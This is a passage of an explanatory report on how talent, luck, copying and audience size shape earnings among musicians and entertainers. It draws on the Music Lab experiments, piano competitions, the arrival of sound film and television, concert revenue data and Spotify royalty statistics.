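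In the arts, even people who listen carefully to the same performances often disagree about who is best. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law collected results from 370 editions of classical music competitions held between 1979 and 2021, where a jury and the audience each chose a winner. The jury and audience agreed almost 40% of the time overall, 75% of the time in conducting competitions, and only 27% of the time in piano competitions. If there were four finalists, random choices would match 25% of the time. This suggests that there is often no obvious best among top performers, though audiences may still be able to tell a good pianist from a bad one, since finalists are a highly selected group.

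### The same songs in separate worlds

Luck would be easier to separate from talent if history could be run several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this on a small scale with 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Visitors to their site, Music Lab, could play any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

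The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, and their visitors were alike on average. If a song was a hit in one world and a flop in another, the song itself could not be the reason.

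The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first version showed the songs in a grid, arranged at random for each visitor. In the second, the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Salganik and Watts report that a visitor's chance of playing the current number one rose from about 20% in the first version to almost 50% in the second, while the chance of playing a song in the middle of the ranking fell from about 7% to 5%.

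Success became much more unequal as a result. The Gini coefficient measures this on a scale from 0, where all songs are equally popular, to 1, where one song gets every download. In the second version, the coefficient was 0.19 when people chose independently and ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the first version's worlds, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. So a large part of the inequality came from people seeing what others had chosen.

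Success also became less predictable. A song's market share differed more between one world and another than between two random halves of the independent group. But quality, measured by a song's popularity among people choosing independently, still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while nearly any result was possible for the others. In the second version, one song came first in seven of the eight worlds, but in the eighth it lost to a song that was not especially popular elsewhere.

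That last detail comes from the main challenge to the experiment, van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), which argues that crowds usually correct their early mistakes. Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A over song B if left to themselves, but by chance 95% of the first listeners chose A. If the next listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of them will choose it, a smaller majority than the one they saw. If this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the next group will choose it. A can keep its lead for good only if its share among new listeners is at least as large as its share so far.

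Van de Rijt split each Music Lab world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking by independent choosers. The later half matched that ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version of the experiment, the correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 in the earlier half to 0.73–0.81 in the later half. Independent choosers' own downloads would have had a correlation of about 0.79, because small samples are noisy.

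*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, was a harsher test. Partway through, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt's reanalysis shows that the best song recovered. Among the second half of visitors after the switch, it had 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other, even though the switch had put it at the bottom of the list.

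This is good evidence against the idea that copying alone can keep a bad song on top, but much weaker evidence against Adler's theory. Van de Rijt deliberately leaves out situations where popularity makes a product more valuable or where unpopular products are hard to find. In Adler's theory, fans value popularity because it gives them something to talk about, but Music Lab's visitors could not talk to each other on the site. Radio stations and record shops also make unpopular music harder to find, whereas Music Lab listed every song on the same page.

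Even when songs are ranked correctly, their audiences can be very unequal. In Music Lab, the order of the songs moved towards what independent listeners would have chosen, but inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, settled well above its level in the independent condition. The best song may deserve to come first without deserving an audience several times larger than the tenth-best song's.

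People's willingness to explore also affected how predictable success was. Salganik and Watts repeated the second version with 2,930 older and more international visitors, who played about twice as many songs each. Downloads in the two worlds were about as unequal as before, but success was more predictable, probably because good songs were less likely to go unheard. In the original experiments, the median visitor had played one song.

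We can't tell from Music Lab how rare exceptional musicians are, because the researchers had removed most of the range of talent. They drew about 200 bands from roughly 1,000 that paid a music website for extra features, after finding that many of the site's other bands had very poor recordings. They then rejected 51 of the 200 for being too well known, which left a group of reasonably competent unknowns. Among people like that, luck and copying can decide who becomes popular. The experiment offers little evidence on whether they also explain the difference between those bands and the Beatles.

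### A lucky place in the running order

Classical piano competitions provide a test among much better musicians, whose careers are at stake. Pianists who do well at the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels later have more successful careers, but that could be because they are better pianists. About 85 pianists usually enter, according to *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, an earlier study of the competition's rankings.

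Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, noticed that the pianists play in a randomly drawn order, which affects where they finish. This creates a natural experiment, in which the playing order is what economists call an instrumental variable. Suppose that pianists with a bad slot finish three places lower on average and have made fewer recordings years later. The draw is unrelated to how well anyone plays, so if it affects careers only through the ranking, the lower ranking must have caused the difference in recordings.

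Using eleven consecutive competitions, Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a high finish leads to later success, even after accounting for the pianist's ability. Adler suggests that the result serves as a focal point, because concertgoers may think all the finalists are equally talented but want to hear the ones other people will be hearing. Terviö's theory also fits, because concert promoters can use a prize as evidence of talent instead of paying to try everybody. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't rule out that winners become better pianists afterwards because they get more concerts and play with better orchestras. Under any of these explanations, a random draw gave one pianist a better career than another who played equally well in the competition.

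Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, found that a randomly assigned running order also swayed the expert judges of the New Wave song contest, with weaker signs of the same effect in Eurovision finals. However, Asmat and colleagues found that in classical competitions, winning the audience prize predicted winning later competitions, while being the jury's first choice did not. Their research concerns prizes rather than earnings and doesn't use a random draw, so it doesn't overturn the piano result, but it is a reason not to assume that every prize launches a career.

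### Where musical ability comes from

If nearly anyone could become an excellent musician by practising, top ability would be rare only because few people put in the hours. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), by Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, is the best-known evidence for this view. It compared violin students in Berlin. By the age of 18, the ten best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours, ten good ones for about 5,300, and ten who were training to be music teachers for about 3,400. The students estimated these hours from memory, and the figures don't show whether practice made the best students good or whether children who were already good enjoyed practising more.

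Later work found a smaller role for practice. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled many studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) and found that practice accounted for about 21% of the differences in musical performance. The other 79% includes the effects of teaching, starting age and errors in measuring practice and performance, so it isn't all inborn talent.

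Comparing twins helps to separate the effects of practice and genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some respect, genes are probably part of the reason. Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied about 10,500 Swedish twins in *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014). They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 40% to 70% of the variation in how much people practised. People who practised more were also better at telling rhythms, melodies and pitches apart. But when one identical twin had practised more than the other, the two did equally well on the tests. The link between practice and this kind of ability therefore seems to come mostly from genes that affect both.

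Nobody can play a violin concerto without years of practice, whatever their genes. But the twins took listening tests, and the result suggests that practice does little for a person's ear, which may limit how far the same training can take different people.

None of this research measures how many people could be stars. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a particular population is due to genetic differences, so a highly heritable trait can still be common. In a country of 250 million adults, there would be 25,000 potential stars if one in 10,000 could reach the highest level with the right training, but only 25 if one in ten million could. Rosen's explanation works well if there are 25 potential stars and poorly if there are 25,000, and twin studies can't show which number is closer to the truth. The twin studies also don't measure charm, songwriting or stage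 presence.

### How many names can an audience know?

The piano and Music Lab results both suggest that able performers outnumber famous ones, even though few people can play at that level. One reason is that audiences have limited time. Salganik and Watts cite a figure of about 6,500 new major-label albums a year, from before streaming became dominant. At 45 minutes each, playing them all once would take more than 13 hours a day.

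Limited attention doesn't produce stars on its own. Imagine 10,000 equally good musicians and a million listeners, each with time for 50 favourites. If the listeners choose independently, every musician ends up with about 5,000 fans. If they all choose the same 50, those musicians have a million fans each and the other 9,950 have none. The total amount of attention is the same in both cases. It becomes concentrated when listeners copy each other, want music they can talk about with others, or hear only what a radio station plays.

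If another 10,000 equally good musicians enter and listeners choose independently, everyone's audience falls by half, to 2,500. If listeners copy one another completely, the same 50 people can remain stars while the number of unknowns more than doubles. Real listeners fall somewhere in between, but the example shows that training more people to a high standard need not create more stars or make the existing ones poorer.

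Rosen's and Adler's theories therefore both suggest that most people who might move into the arts will probably earn little from work that can be copied. In Rosen's theory, top ability is rare, so training will turn most entrants into competent performers who lose to better ones. Adler's theory allows that many entrants may be as good as the stars and still not find an audience, because fame is scarce.

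The explanations differ more on what could be done about the concentration of earnings. France passed a law in the 1990s that required 40% of the songs on the radio to be in French. On Rosen's view, a quota like that makes people listen to worse music, while on Adler's, listeners may lose little, because they could enjoy a local star just as much once their friends knew her too. Adler proposes taxing CDs and giving each artist a limited number of rebate certificates to hand out to buyers. Once an artist ran out, her fans would have to pay the tax or choose somebody else. If Terviö is right, it would be more useful to pay for newcomers' first chances or make them cheaper. A musician who can record a song at home and put it online no longer needs a label to risk $500,000 on her, though she still needs people to listen.

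Fame matters much less where customers want a job done competently and don't care who else has hired the same person. Adler's example is a plumber, who gets about as much work as any other plumber of the same ability. A piano teacher is more like a plumber than a recording star. Parents may ask other parents for a recommendation, but they will usually accept a competent teacher who isn't well known.

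## What happened to entertainers when recording and television enlarged audiences?

Sound film in the late 1920s and television in the late 1940s let American performers reach far larger audiences. In Koenig's model, this enriches the stars and drives out many of the rest. With sound film, one recorded orchestra could accompany a film in thousands of cinemas, and with television, a stage act could reach a whole city at once. Historical records show fairly well who lost work to sound film, but little about how everyone's earnings changed. The evidence on television is better because television reached some cities years before others.

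### The cinema orchestras

Silent film was a copyable product that created work for musicians, because it needed live music, but probably took work from stage actors. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American musicians' union, credits cinema with a tenfold rise in the number of musicians working in theatres. By 1926 there were 22,000 of them, nearly a fifth of the union's members. Meanwhile, a touring theatre company could play in 1,500 buildings across the country in 1917 but in fewer than 500 by 1927, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), and silent film was probably part of the reason.

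Warner Brothers released the first film with a synchronised musical score in August 1926. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had sound equipment. TIME's *Music* (1929) reported that fifteen musicians at the average wage of $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost between $13,500 and $15,500. Leaving aside running costs, a cinema owner who replaced the musicians would recover the price of the equipment in 15 to 17 weeks.

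Contemporary estimates of the job losses varied widely. TIME reported 35,000 musicians out of work in May 1929, more than had ever played in theatre pits by Leiter's count. Joseph Weber, the union's president, later told TIME the number was 10,000. The union's accounts are a better guide, because working members paid the union 2% of their income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used these accounts to count 19,780 theatre musicians in 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. By 1934 only 4,100 were left, according to Leiter.

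The Depression caused some of that fall. In July 1931, a member of the British Parliament asked how far talking films were to blame for unemployment among musicians. The minister had no information on this and could say only that 4,478 people had registered as unemployed musicians (Hansard, 1931).

To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had affected less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound, and a new union agreement in October 1930 let the main cinemas cut their orchestras all at once. These are the numbers of permanent musicians in the city's cinemas, which were racially segregated:

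| Washington cinemas | Musicians before | Musicians after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 large cinemas that also put on live shows | 78 | 61 |
| 5 first-class city-centre cinemas showing only films | 58 | 8 |
| 5 smaller city-centre cinemas | 5 | 0 |
| 23 neighbourhood cinemas | 29 | 1 |
| 12 cinemas for black audiences | 23 | 2 |
| Total | 193 | 72 |

The large cinemas kept most of their musicians because the orchestras also played for vaudeville acts and gave occasional concerts. Nearly all the musicians who had only accompanied films lost their jobs.

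### What the musicians did next

The Washington survey followed 101 of the white musicians who had lost their jobs. About a year later, 20 had left the city and 8 could not be traced. Of the other 73, only 11 had full-time work in music, mostly in hotels and restaurants. Another 19 had part-time music work, 21 had found jobs outside music, and 22 had no job.

The survey's interviewer visited about 50 of the musicians at home. One man who had earned $75 a week in a cinema was teaching at a college for about $40 a month and earning less than $20 a week from private lessons. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at $10 a week, plus $15 for doing the cinema's advertising. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store. A few were content with the change, including a musician who had been studying law and now practised it. The interviewer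 found only two or three cases of dire need, but most of the musicians were unhappy with their new work and hoped to return to music.

Several of those who stayed in music had fallen back on personal work, mainly giving lessons. The piano teacher's case suggested that such work produces few stars, but it isn't necessarily well paid. Lessons replaced only part of what these musicians had earned in the orchestra pit.

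Sound film also created jobs, though rarely for the people who had lost them. In Washington, 34 projectionists' assistants became fully licensed operators, and their pay rose from about $15 a week to between $40 and $85. Film studios needed only 150 to 175 musicians a week, according to TIME, but paid them $350 to $600, roughly six to ten times the average cinema wage. Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles seeking this work. Almost all of them failed, Leiter writes, and the union eventually let its Los Angeles branch bar newcomers from film jobs. Radio also hired musicians, but the union's president estimated that only 500 or 600 nationwide made a living from it, not counting featured stars.

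A few hundred well-paid recording jobs replaced thousands of ordinary ones, roughly as superstar theory predicts. The example is imperfect because the studio players, though highly skilled, were mostly anonymous rather than stars. Nobody measured how earnings changed across the whole profession, so it is unclear how much more unequal musicians' pay became.

### The campaign against "canned music"

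The union at first relied on its contracts. Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York branch's magazine, reports that strikes in St. Louis in 1927 won seven weeks' full pay for cinema musicians who no longer had to play. At one cinema in Akron, Ohio, the musicians had to sit in the pit for three hours each weekday but played for 15 minutes. These arrangements ended as the contracts ran out, and strikes in other cities did not stop the layoffs.

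Some branches wanted members to refuse to make recordings. James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch, argued that musicians differed from other workers replaced by machines because they were making the replacement themselves. Weber opposed a ban because he thought that nobody could hold back a new technology for long, and that the studios would offer the best players annual salaries to leave the union. The union's conventions of 1928 and 1929 sided with him and paid for a publicity campaign instead.

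The union ran advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, including one that showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled. In 1930 it set up a Music Defense League, which people could join by posting a coupon calling for live music in theatres. The union received more than three million coupons. The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years, and Leiter thinks that at best it slowed the job losses.

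Meanwhile, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. Many people may have sincerely preferred an orchestra, but sending in a coupon took almost no effort, and too few of them stayed away from sound films to make cinemas rehire musicians. Forecasts that rely on people saying they prefer human work should therefore be treated with caution. The preference can still support jobs where customers will pay for it. Cinema musicians lost work, but live music survived in bars, hotels and concert halls, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes.

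### How television reached some cities first

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also considered television in its 1931 article on the amusement industry, and thought it "impossible even to guess" what the effects would be. Koenig was able to measure some of them, in a study published in its final form in 2023, because of three features of television's early history.

The first television stations had to film live and close to their antennas. They seldom relayed programmes from other cities because the picture was poor, so each city with a station needed its own performers. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television gave them audiences roughly ten times as large. One of the new local stars was Korla Pandit, a Los Angeles organist who pretended to be Indian and performed several days a week in a jewelled turban.

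The government also decided where stations could open. The Federal Communications Commission ranked places for licences by fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 it stopped issuing licences for four years after finding that an error in its model of signal range had let neighbouring stations interfere with each other. Some places next in line missed out for a reason unrelated to their entertainers, so they show what would probably have happened without a station.

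Local filming ended after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956. Stations could broadcast good recordings made anywhere, and filming moved to a few national centres. A local station no longer gave local performers a larger audience, so if local stations had raised the pay of top entertainers, that effect should have faded.

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each a town or city and the area its workers commute from. He used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to follow actors, dancers, musicians and other entertainers, as well as athletes through 1960. Local filming took place in about 36 of these markets (5%) in 1949.

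He compared them using a method called **difference-in-differences**. Suppose the share of entertainers with very high pay rises from 4% to 9% in cities that get a station, and from 4% to 5% in cities that don't. The second group's one-point increase would probably have happened anyway, so the method attributes the other four points to television. It accounts for permanent differences between cities and for national changes in each occupation, but it relies on the two groups having followed similar paths before television arrived.

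### More top earners and fewer jobs in the middle

Koenig's main measure is the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of *all* American earners. In the 1950 census this meant at least $8,050 a year. A local station raised the share by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 4%, so it roughly doubled. Further down the national pay scale, the effect weakened and then reversed:

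| Position among all US earners | Number of entertainers at this level after a station opened |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | About doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom 25% | Rose |

This is close to what the assignment model predicts, including the loss of jobs in the middle. The increase at the top is 92% in the main analysis, 133% when measured per resident, and 199% in raw numbers of people.

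Koenig also estimates that the share of local entertainers' earnings going to the top 1% rose by 57%, the share going to the top 0.1% by 97%, and the share going to the top 10% by 26%. The census did not record exact wages above a certain level (**top-coding**), so Koenig assumed that high earnings followed a Pareto distribution and calculated all three shares from it. Under that assumption, the shares have to change in about these proportions, so the three figures are not separate evidence that the gains were greatest at the very top. The estimate is equivalent to the Pareto exponent falling from 2 to about 1.67, which would raise the top 1% share from 10% to about 16%. The results in the table don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence that the gains were concentrated at the top.

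Access to television reduced total employment of entertainers by about 13%, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023). The paper also reports the doubling at the top, but that comes from a different comparison and is the effect of having a station that filmed locally. Signals reached well beyond the places where stations filmed, so a town on the edge of a city's signal could lose audiences for its own performers without gaining any television stars.

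The job loss is also less certain than the gains at the top, with a margin of error that runs from about 1% to more than 20%. When Koenig adjusts for differences in population, such as age and density, the estimate falls to about 11% and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The gains in top entertainers' pay came almost entirely from places where two or more stations competed. In places with only one station, the share of entertainers in the national top 1% hardly changed. Where the licence freeze kept out a second station, top pay also showed no clear increase. There were few such places, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a station with no local rival could keep most of the extra revenue. A modern performer's pay may therefore depend on how many platforms or employers are bidding for her as well as how many people she can reach.

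### Could something else explain the results?

Cities that got television early were bigger than average and might have been getting richer in ways that would have helped entertainers even without television. The best check on this comes from places where the freeze blocked a planned station. The share of top-earning entertainers did not change there, and the number of entertainers did not change in places the blocked stations' signals would have reached.

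Koenig found no increase in the chances of doctors, engineers, managers and service-industry professionals reaching the national top 1% when a station opened, although a local boom should have helped these well-paid groups as well as entertainers.

The timing also fits, since the difference between places that had filmed television early and other places had disappeared by 1970. A rougher analysis that compares whole states shows a less consistent pattern, with an effect of about 23 percentage points in 1950, close to zero in 1960, and about 9 in 1970. Because the census takes place only every ten years, the main result depends heavily on the 1950 census.

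Entertainers' answers to census questions about recent moves show little sign that stars moved to cities with stations, which would have raised top pay there without anyone earning more than before. Even on the least favourable reading of the data, migration would explain only a quarter of the effect. Leaving out the areas next to television cities, where people could commute to a station, also made little difference.

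Early television seems to have drawn mostly on established talent instead of rewarding a new kind. It often broadcast existing vaudeville acts, and the trade press complained that it poached stars instead of developing its own. Koenig took a list of around 100 leading television performers from a 1949 yearbook and found 59 of them in the 1940 census. About 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners, after adjusting for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. Sound film may have rewarded different talent from silent film. According to Hanssen (2019), film historians have long believed that it cut short the careers of some silent-film stars.

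So television mostly made successful people more successful. They weren't necessarily the most talented, because someone who was well paid in 1940 may already have been famous, and stations had good reason to hire a familiar name. The study shows that larger audiences increase the rewards at the top, but it can't show whether those rewards go to talent, as Rosen thought, or to fame, as Adler thought.

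### Larger audiences, but no rush of new performers

Television is good evidence that rewards go mostly to a few when one performance can reach many people. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if millions of former office workers became performers. Koenig studied a change in audience size, and the number of entertainers fell. A shift to creative work would increase the number of entertainers, which could lower ordinary performers' pay even if audiences stayed the same size. The 13% job loss therefore can't be used to predict how many newcomers the arts could absorb.

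Because the census top-codes incomes, the study can count the entertainers who reached the national top 1% but can't distinguish somebody just above the cut-off from somebody earning twenty times as much. Like the Bureau's pay survey, the census figures probably also miss some of what performers earned through their own businesses. The data mostly don't show the very highest incomes, which are what people usually have in mind when they talk about superstars.

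The study is also clearest about the step from a theatre audience to a city-wide one, which created many local stars, each with a city to themselves. The next step, from local to national television, probably concentrated success much more, but it reached the whole country at about the same time, so there were no untouched places for comparison. Korla Pandit's career gives some idea of what that shift meant for a local star. He tried to become famous nationally and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at venues ranging from concert halls to shopping-mall openings.

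## How concentrated are earnings in music?

Box-office reports and streaming royalties show the very biggest successes, which Koenig's census data does not show. But box-office and royalty figures measure an act's revenue, not its take-home income, so estimating musicians' incomes requires separate evidence.

### The top 1% of touring acts

The longest record of concert revenue comes from Pollstar, the concert industry's trade magazine, which has collected ticket sales and prices from venue managers since 1981. Connolly and Krueger (2005), in *Rockonomics*, used its reports on 270,679 performances in the United States up to 2003 and ranked performers by their ticket revenue each year:

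| Share of US concert revenue | 1982 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of performers | 26% | 56% |
| Next 4% | 36% | 28% |
| Other 95% | 38% | 16% |

The next 4% were successful acts by any ordinary standard, and they lost ground too.

Alan Krueger updated the figures in 2018 in *The Economics of the International Live Music Business*, this time for the whole world. He found that the top 1% took 40% of revenue in 1987 and 60% in 2017, while the top 5%'s share rose from 75% to 85%. The two series cover different areas, but together they suggest that most of the increase came before streaming.

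Some of the increase may come from how Pollstar gathered its data. Many more venues began reporting in the 1980s, while the major acts were mostly in the database from the start. Suppose the database lists 1,000 acts with total revenue of $100 million, and the top ten earn $30 million. It then adds 1,000 bar bands that were playing all along, with total revenue of $2 million. The top 1% is now 20 acts. If those acts earn $45 million, the top 1%'s share rises from 30% to 44%, although nothing has changed in the music business.

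Krueger also has evidence that doesn't depend on how many bar bands are in the list. He measured stardom by the millimetres of print each artist had in *The Rolling Stone Encyclopedia of Rock & Roll*, and found that the extra revenue associated with more print grew over time. Concentration therefore probably rose, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

Ticket revenue also includes money that artists don't keep. In a typical contract that Connolly and Krueger describe, the band gets the first $100,000 of ticket sales, the promoter gets the next $72,500 for expenses and profit, and the band gets 85% of the rest. The band therefore gets 58% of the revenue from a $172,500 concert and 76% from a $500,000 concert. Bands then pay for their own travel and crew. Krueger's breakdown of American music revenue in 2017 implies that artists kept about 40% of the money left to cover their touring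 costs, fees and own income.

### Why did tickets become so expensive?

Average concert prices rose 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17% and ticket sales fell. *The Economics of Real Superstars* (Krueger, 2005) considers five possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the rise in concert ticket prices was that performers had started charging what scalpers used to charge. At a Bruce Springsteen concert in Philadelphia in 2002, every ticket had a list price of $75, and resold tickets went for about $280 on average. But prices also surged at concerts that failed to sell out, where nobody needed a scalper. Another possible explanation was a stronger superstar effect. Krueger found that the effect had strengthened, but not at the time prices surged.

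Rising costs could also have pushed up concert prices. A concert takes as many people and hours to play as it did 20 years earlier, so a band's costs tend to rise faster than those of a factory that keeps getting more efficient. Economists call this Baumol and Bowen's disease. It could explain a slow, steady increase in prices, but not a sudden one. Many people blamed Clear Channel, a radio company that had bought a large concert promoter. But prices had not risen faster in the cities and states where it promoted more of the concerts, and they had also risen sharply in Canada and Europe.

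Krueger tentatively favoured the fifth explanation, which he named after David Bowie, who had predicted that recorded music would become like running water and that musicians would have to tour. Concerts used to help sell albums, which gave bands a reason to keep tickets cheap. Suppose a band can sell 10,000 tickets at $30 or 8,000 at $40. Ticket sales alone bring in $300,000 at the lower price and $320,000 at the higher one. If each concertgoer also buys albums that earn the band $12, the totals become $420,000 and $416,000, so the band earns more by charging $30. Once fans copy the albums for free, the band earns more by charging $40.

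The best evidence for this is a single comparison between genres. Jazz fans downloaded much less music than rock and pop fans did, and from 1996 to 2003 jazz concert prices rose by 20%, compared with 99% for rock and pop. But these genres differ in many other ways, and Connolly and Krueger still call the cause "something of an open question".

In a talk quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Krueger said that copying had cut the income of the best performers and led them to charge more for live shows. Unknown bands had few record sales to lose and no audience that would pay more. If he is right, changes in work that can be copied, such as recordings, can make earnings from live work more unequal, even though concert halls are no bigger.

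### Touring in 2025 and 2026

The top 100 tours worldwide grossed $9.1 billion in 2025, 86% more than in 2019, according to Billboard data in Steiner (2026), *Live Music 2026*. Their audiences grew by 41%. Steiner also cites Goldman Sachs's figure of $38.2 billion for worldwide live music revenue in 2025, including sponsorship, so the top 100 tours brought in roughly a quarter of the total.

Pollstar's *2025 Year End Business Analysis* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure of $8.9 billion for the top 100, down 6% from the record in 2024. Beyoncé, Oasis and Coldplay each grossed around $400 million. The average stadium concert took in $7.11 million, up 19% from a year earlier, while the average show in a venue with 750 seats or fewer took in $10,627, down 5%. One stadium concert therefore grossed as much as about 670 of those small shows. Average takings also rose in five of the six size groups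 between the smallest venues and the stadiums, so growth was not limited to the largest shows.

*Mid-Year Business Analysis* (Allen and Gensler, 2026) reports that the top 100 acts grossed a record $3.16 billion in the six months to mid-May 2026. The ten highest-grossing acts took 36% of that. Many small and mid-sized venues were struggling to cover their costs. Takings at clubs and theatres with a capacity under 2,500 fell by nearly 9% (Barrett Media, 2026).

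The concert promoter Live Nation disputes the idea that demand is concentrated in a few stadium tours. Live Nation's *The Summer Concert Story Nobody Is Telling* reports that almost half of its London events in June were in venues with a capacity under 1,500. But this counts events rather than people, and a promoter would have to sell out a 500-capacity club more than 110 times to reach as many people as one average stadium concert.

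Concert revenue doesn't follow a single Pareto curve. Connolly and Krueger estimated an exponent of 0.45 for 2003, which would mean that the third-biggest act earns about 9% as much as the biggest. In 2025, Coldplay came third and grossed 96% as much as Beyoncé, who came first. Among the top ten acts of early 2026, the biggest grossed $225 million and the tenth $58.5 million, which gives an exponent of about 1.7. The 2003 estimate is probably so low because of the enormous number of tiny acts further down the list. Revenues are much closer together among the top acts, as the limits on venue work would suggest.

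### Spotify's royalties

Spotify publishes enough data to show how revenue from recordings is spread among artists. It paid out more than $11 billion in 2025 (Spotify, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) lists how many artists passed each of several revenue thresholds in 2017 and 2025.

We can calculate a Pareto exponent for the artists between two neighbouring thresholds from the number of artists who reach each one. When one threshold is ten times the other, the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. For example, 1,540 artists generated at least $1 million and 80 generated at least $10 million. The ratio is 19.25, so the exponent is 1.28.

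| Annual royalties | Artists above the lower figure, 2025 | Exponent, 2017 | Exponent, 2025 | Estimated total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 303,200 | 0.59 | 0.57 | $0.7 billion |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 81,100 | 0.74 | 0.77 | $1.9 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 13,800 | 0.97 | 0.95 | $3.2 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,540 | 1.66 | 1.28 | $3.5 billion |
| Over $10 million | 80 | – | – | About $2 billion |

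The estimated totals assume that each tier follows its own Pareto curve, and the last row is roughly what remains of Spotify's $11 billion. When the exponent is below one, the number of artists falls less than tenfold for each tenfold rise in royalties, so the higher tier holds more money than the lower one. The exponent rises above one at around $1 million, and beyond that point higher tiers hold less, so the two tiers on either side of that figure hold the most money. Because the exponent varies so much, no single value works in the top-share formula.

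On these estimates, 1,540 artists generate about half of all royalties. Around 13 million people have uploaded at least one track, but Spotify estimates that only about 250,000 are professionals or trying to become professionals. The 1,540 artists are about 0.01% of all uploaders and 0.6% of the smaller group. The top 1% of the smaller group generate roughly 55% of royalties, which is close to Krueger's figure for concerts, while the top 1% of all uploaders generate about 95%. Any claim about "the top 1% of musicians" should therefore specify how many hobbyists it counts as musicians.

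### Is there a growing middle class?

Spotify argues that streaming has helped less famous artists most. The artist ranked 100,000th by earnings on Spotify generated about $350 in royalties in 2015, while the artist at that rank in 2025 generated more than $7,300, about 21 times as much. Royalties for the tenth-ranked artist grew roughly sevenfold.

If every artist's royalties tripled, each artist's share would stay the same, but the number of very high earners would grow fastest. The number of artists above a given threshold would be multiplied by 3 to the power of the Pareto exponent, which means about sixfold growth where the exponent is 1.66 and little more than twofold where it is 0.74. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of artists earning more than $10 million rose from 10 to 80, while the number earning more than $100,000 only a little more than tripled. That difference doesn't by itself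 show that earnings became more concentrated.

It is better to follow a fixed position in the ranking. Some of these figures are estimates from the same curves:

| Position | Royalties in 2017 | Royalties in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | $3.6 million | $10 million | 2.8 times |
| 460th | $1 million | $2.8 million | 2.8 times |
| 4,300th | $100,000 | $340,000 | 3.4 times |
| 23,400th | $10,000 | $50,000 | 5 times |
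| 91,200th | $1,000 | $8,000 | 8 times |

Adding up the tiers gives total payouts of about $3 billion in 2017, so the total grew a little less than fourfold. The 80th and 460th artists therefore get a smaller share of the total than artists at those ranks did in 2017, and the 23,400th gets a larger one. The 100,000th artist's share has almost certainly grown since 2015 too. It would have shrunk only if Spotify had paid out less than about $530 million in 2015, and payouts would then have had to grow almost sixfold by 2017.

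So far this supports Spotify. But many more people now release music, so it is harder to rank 100,000th than it used to be. The number of artists releasing music doubled from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, according to *Music streaming report published*, a 2022 summary by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority of its own study. If the number on Spotify has also doubled since 2015, the 100,000th artist then should be compared with the 200,000th now, who generates roughly $2,100. That is six times the $350 the 100,000th artist generated in 2015, about the same growth as for the tenth artist. There are more artists in the middle now, but someone who starts releasing music today may be no more likely to become one of them.

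British streaming data fit this reading. The Intellectual Property Office (2021), the government agency responsible for copyright, published a study of UK streams in each October from 2014 to 2020. The top 1% of artists had 78% to 80% of streams throughout. If the number of artists doubled over roughly the same period, as the CMA found, the top 1% grew from about 2,000 artists to about 4,000 and kept roughly the same share. Streaming revenue was also growing quickly, so the newcomers were dividing a larger sum.

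### Who gets the royalties?

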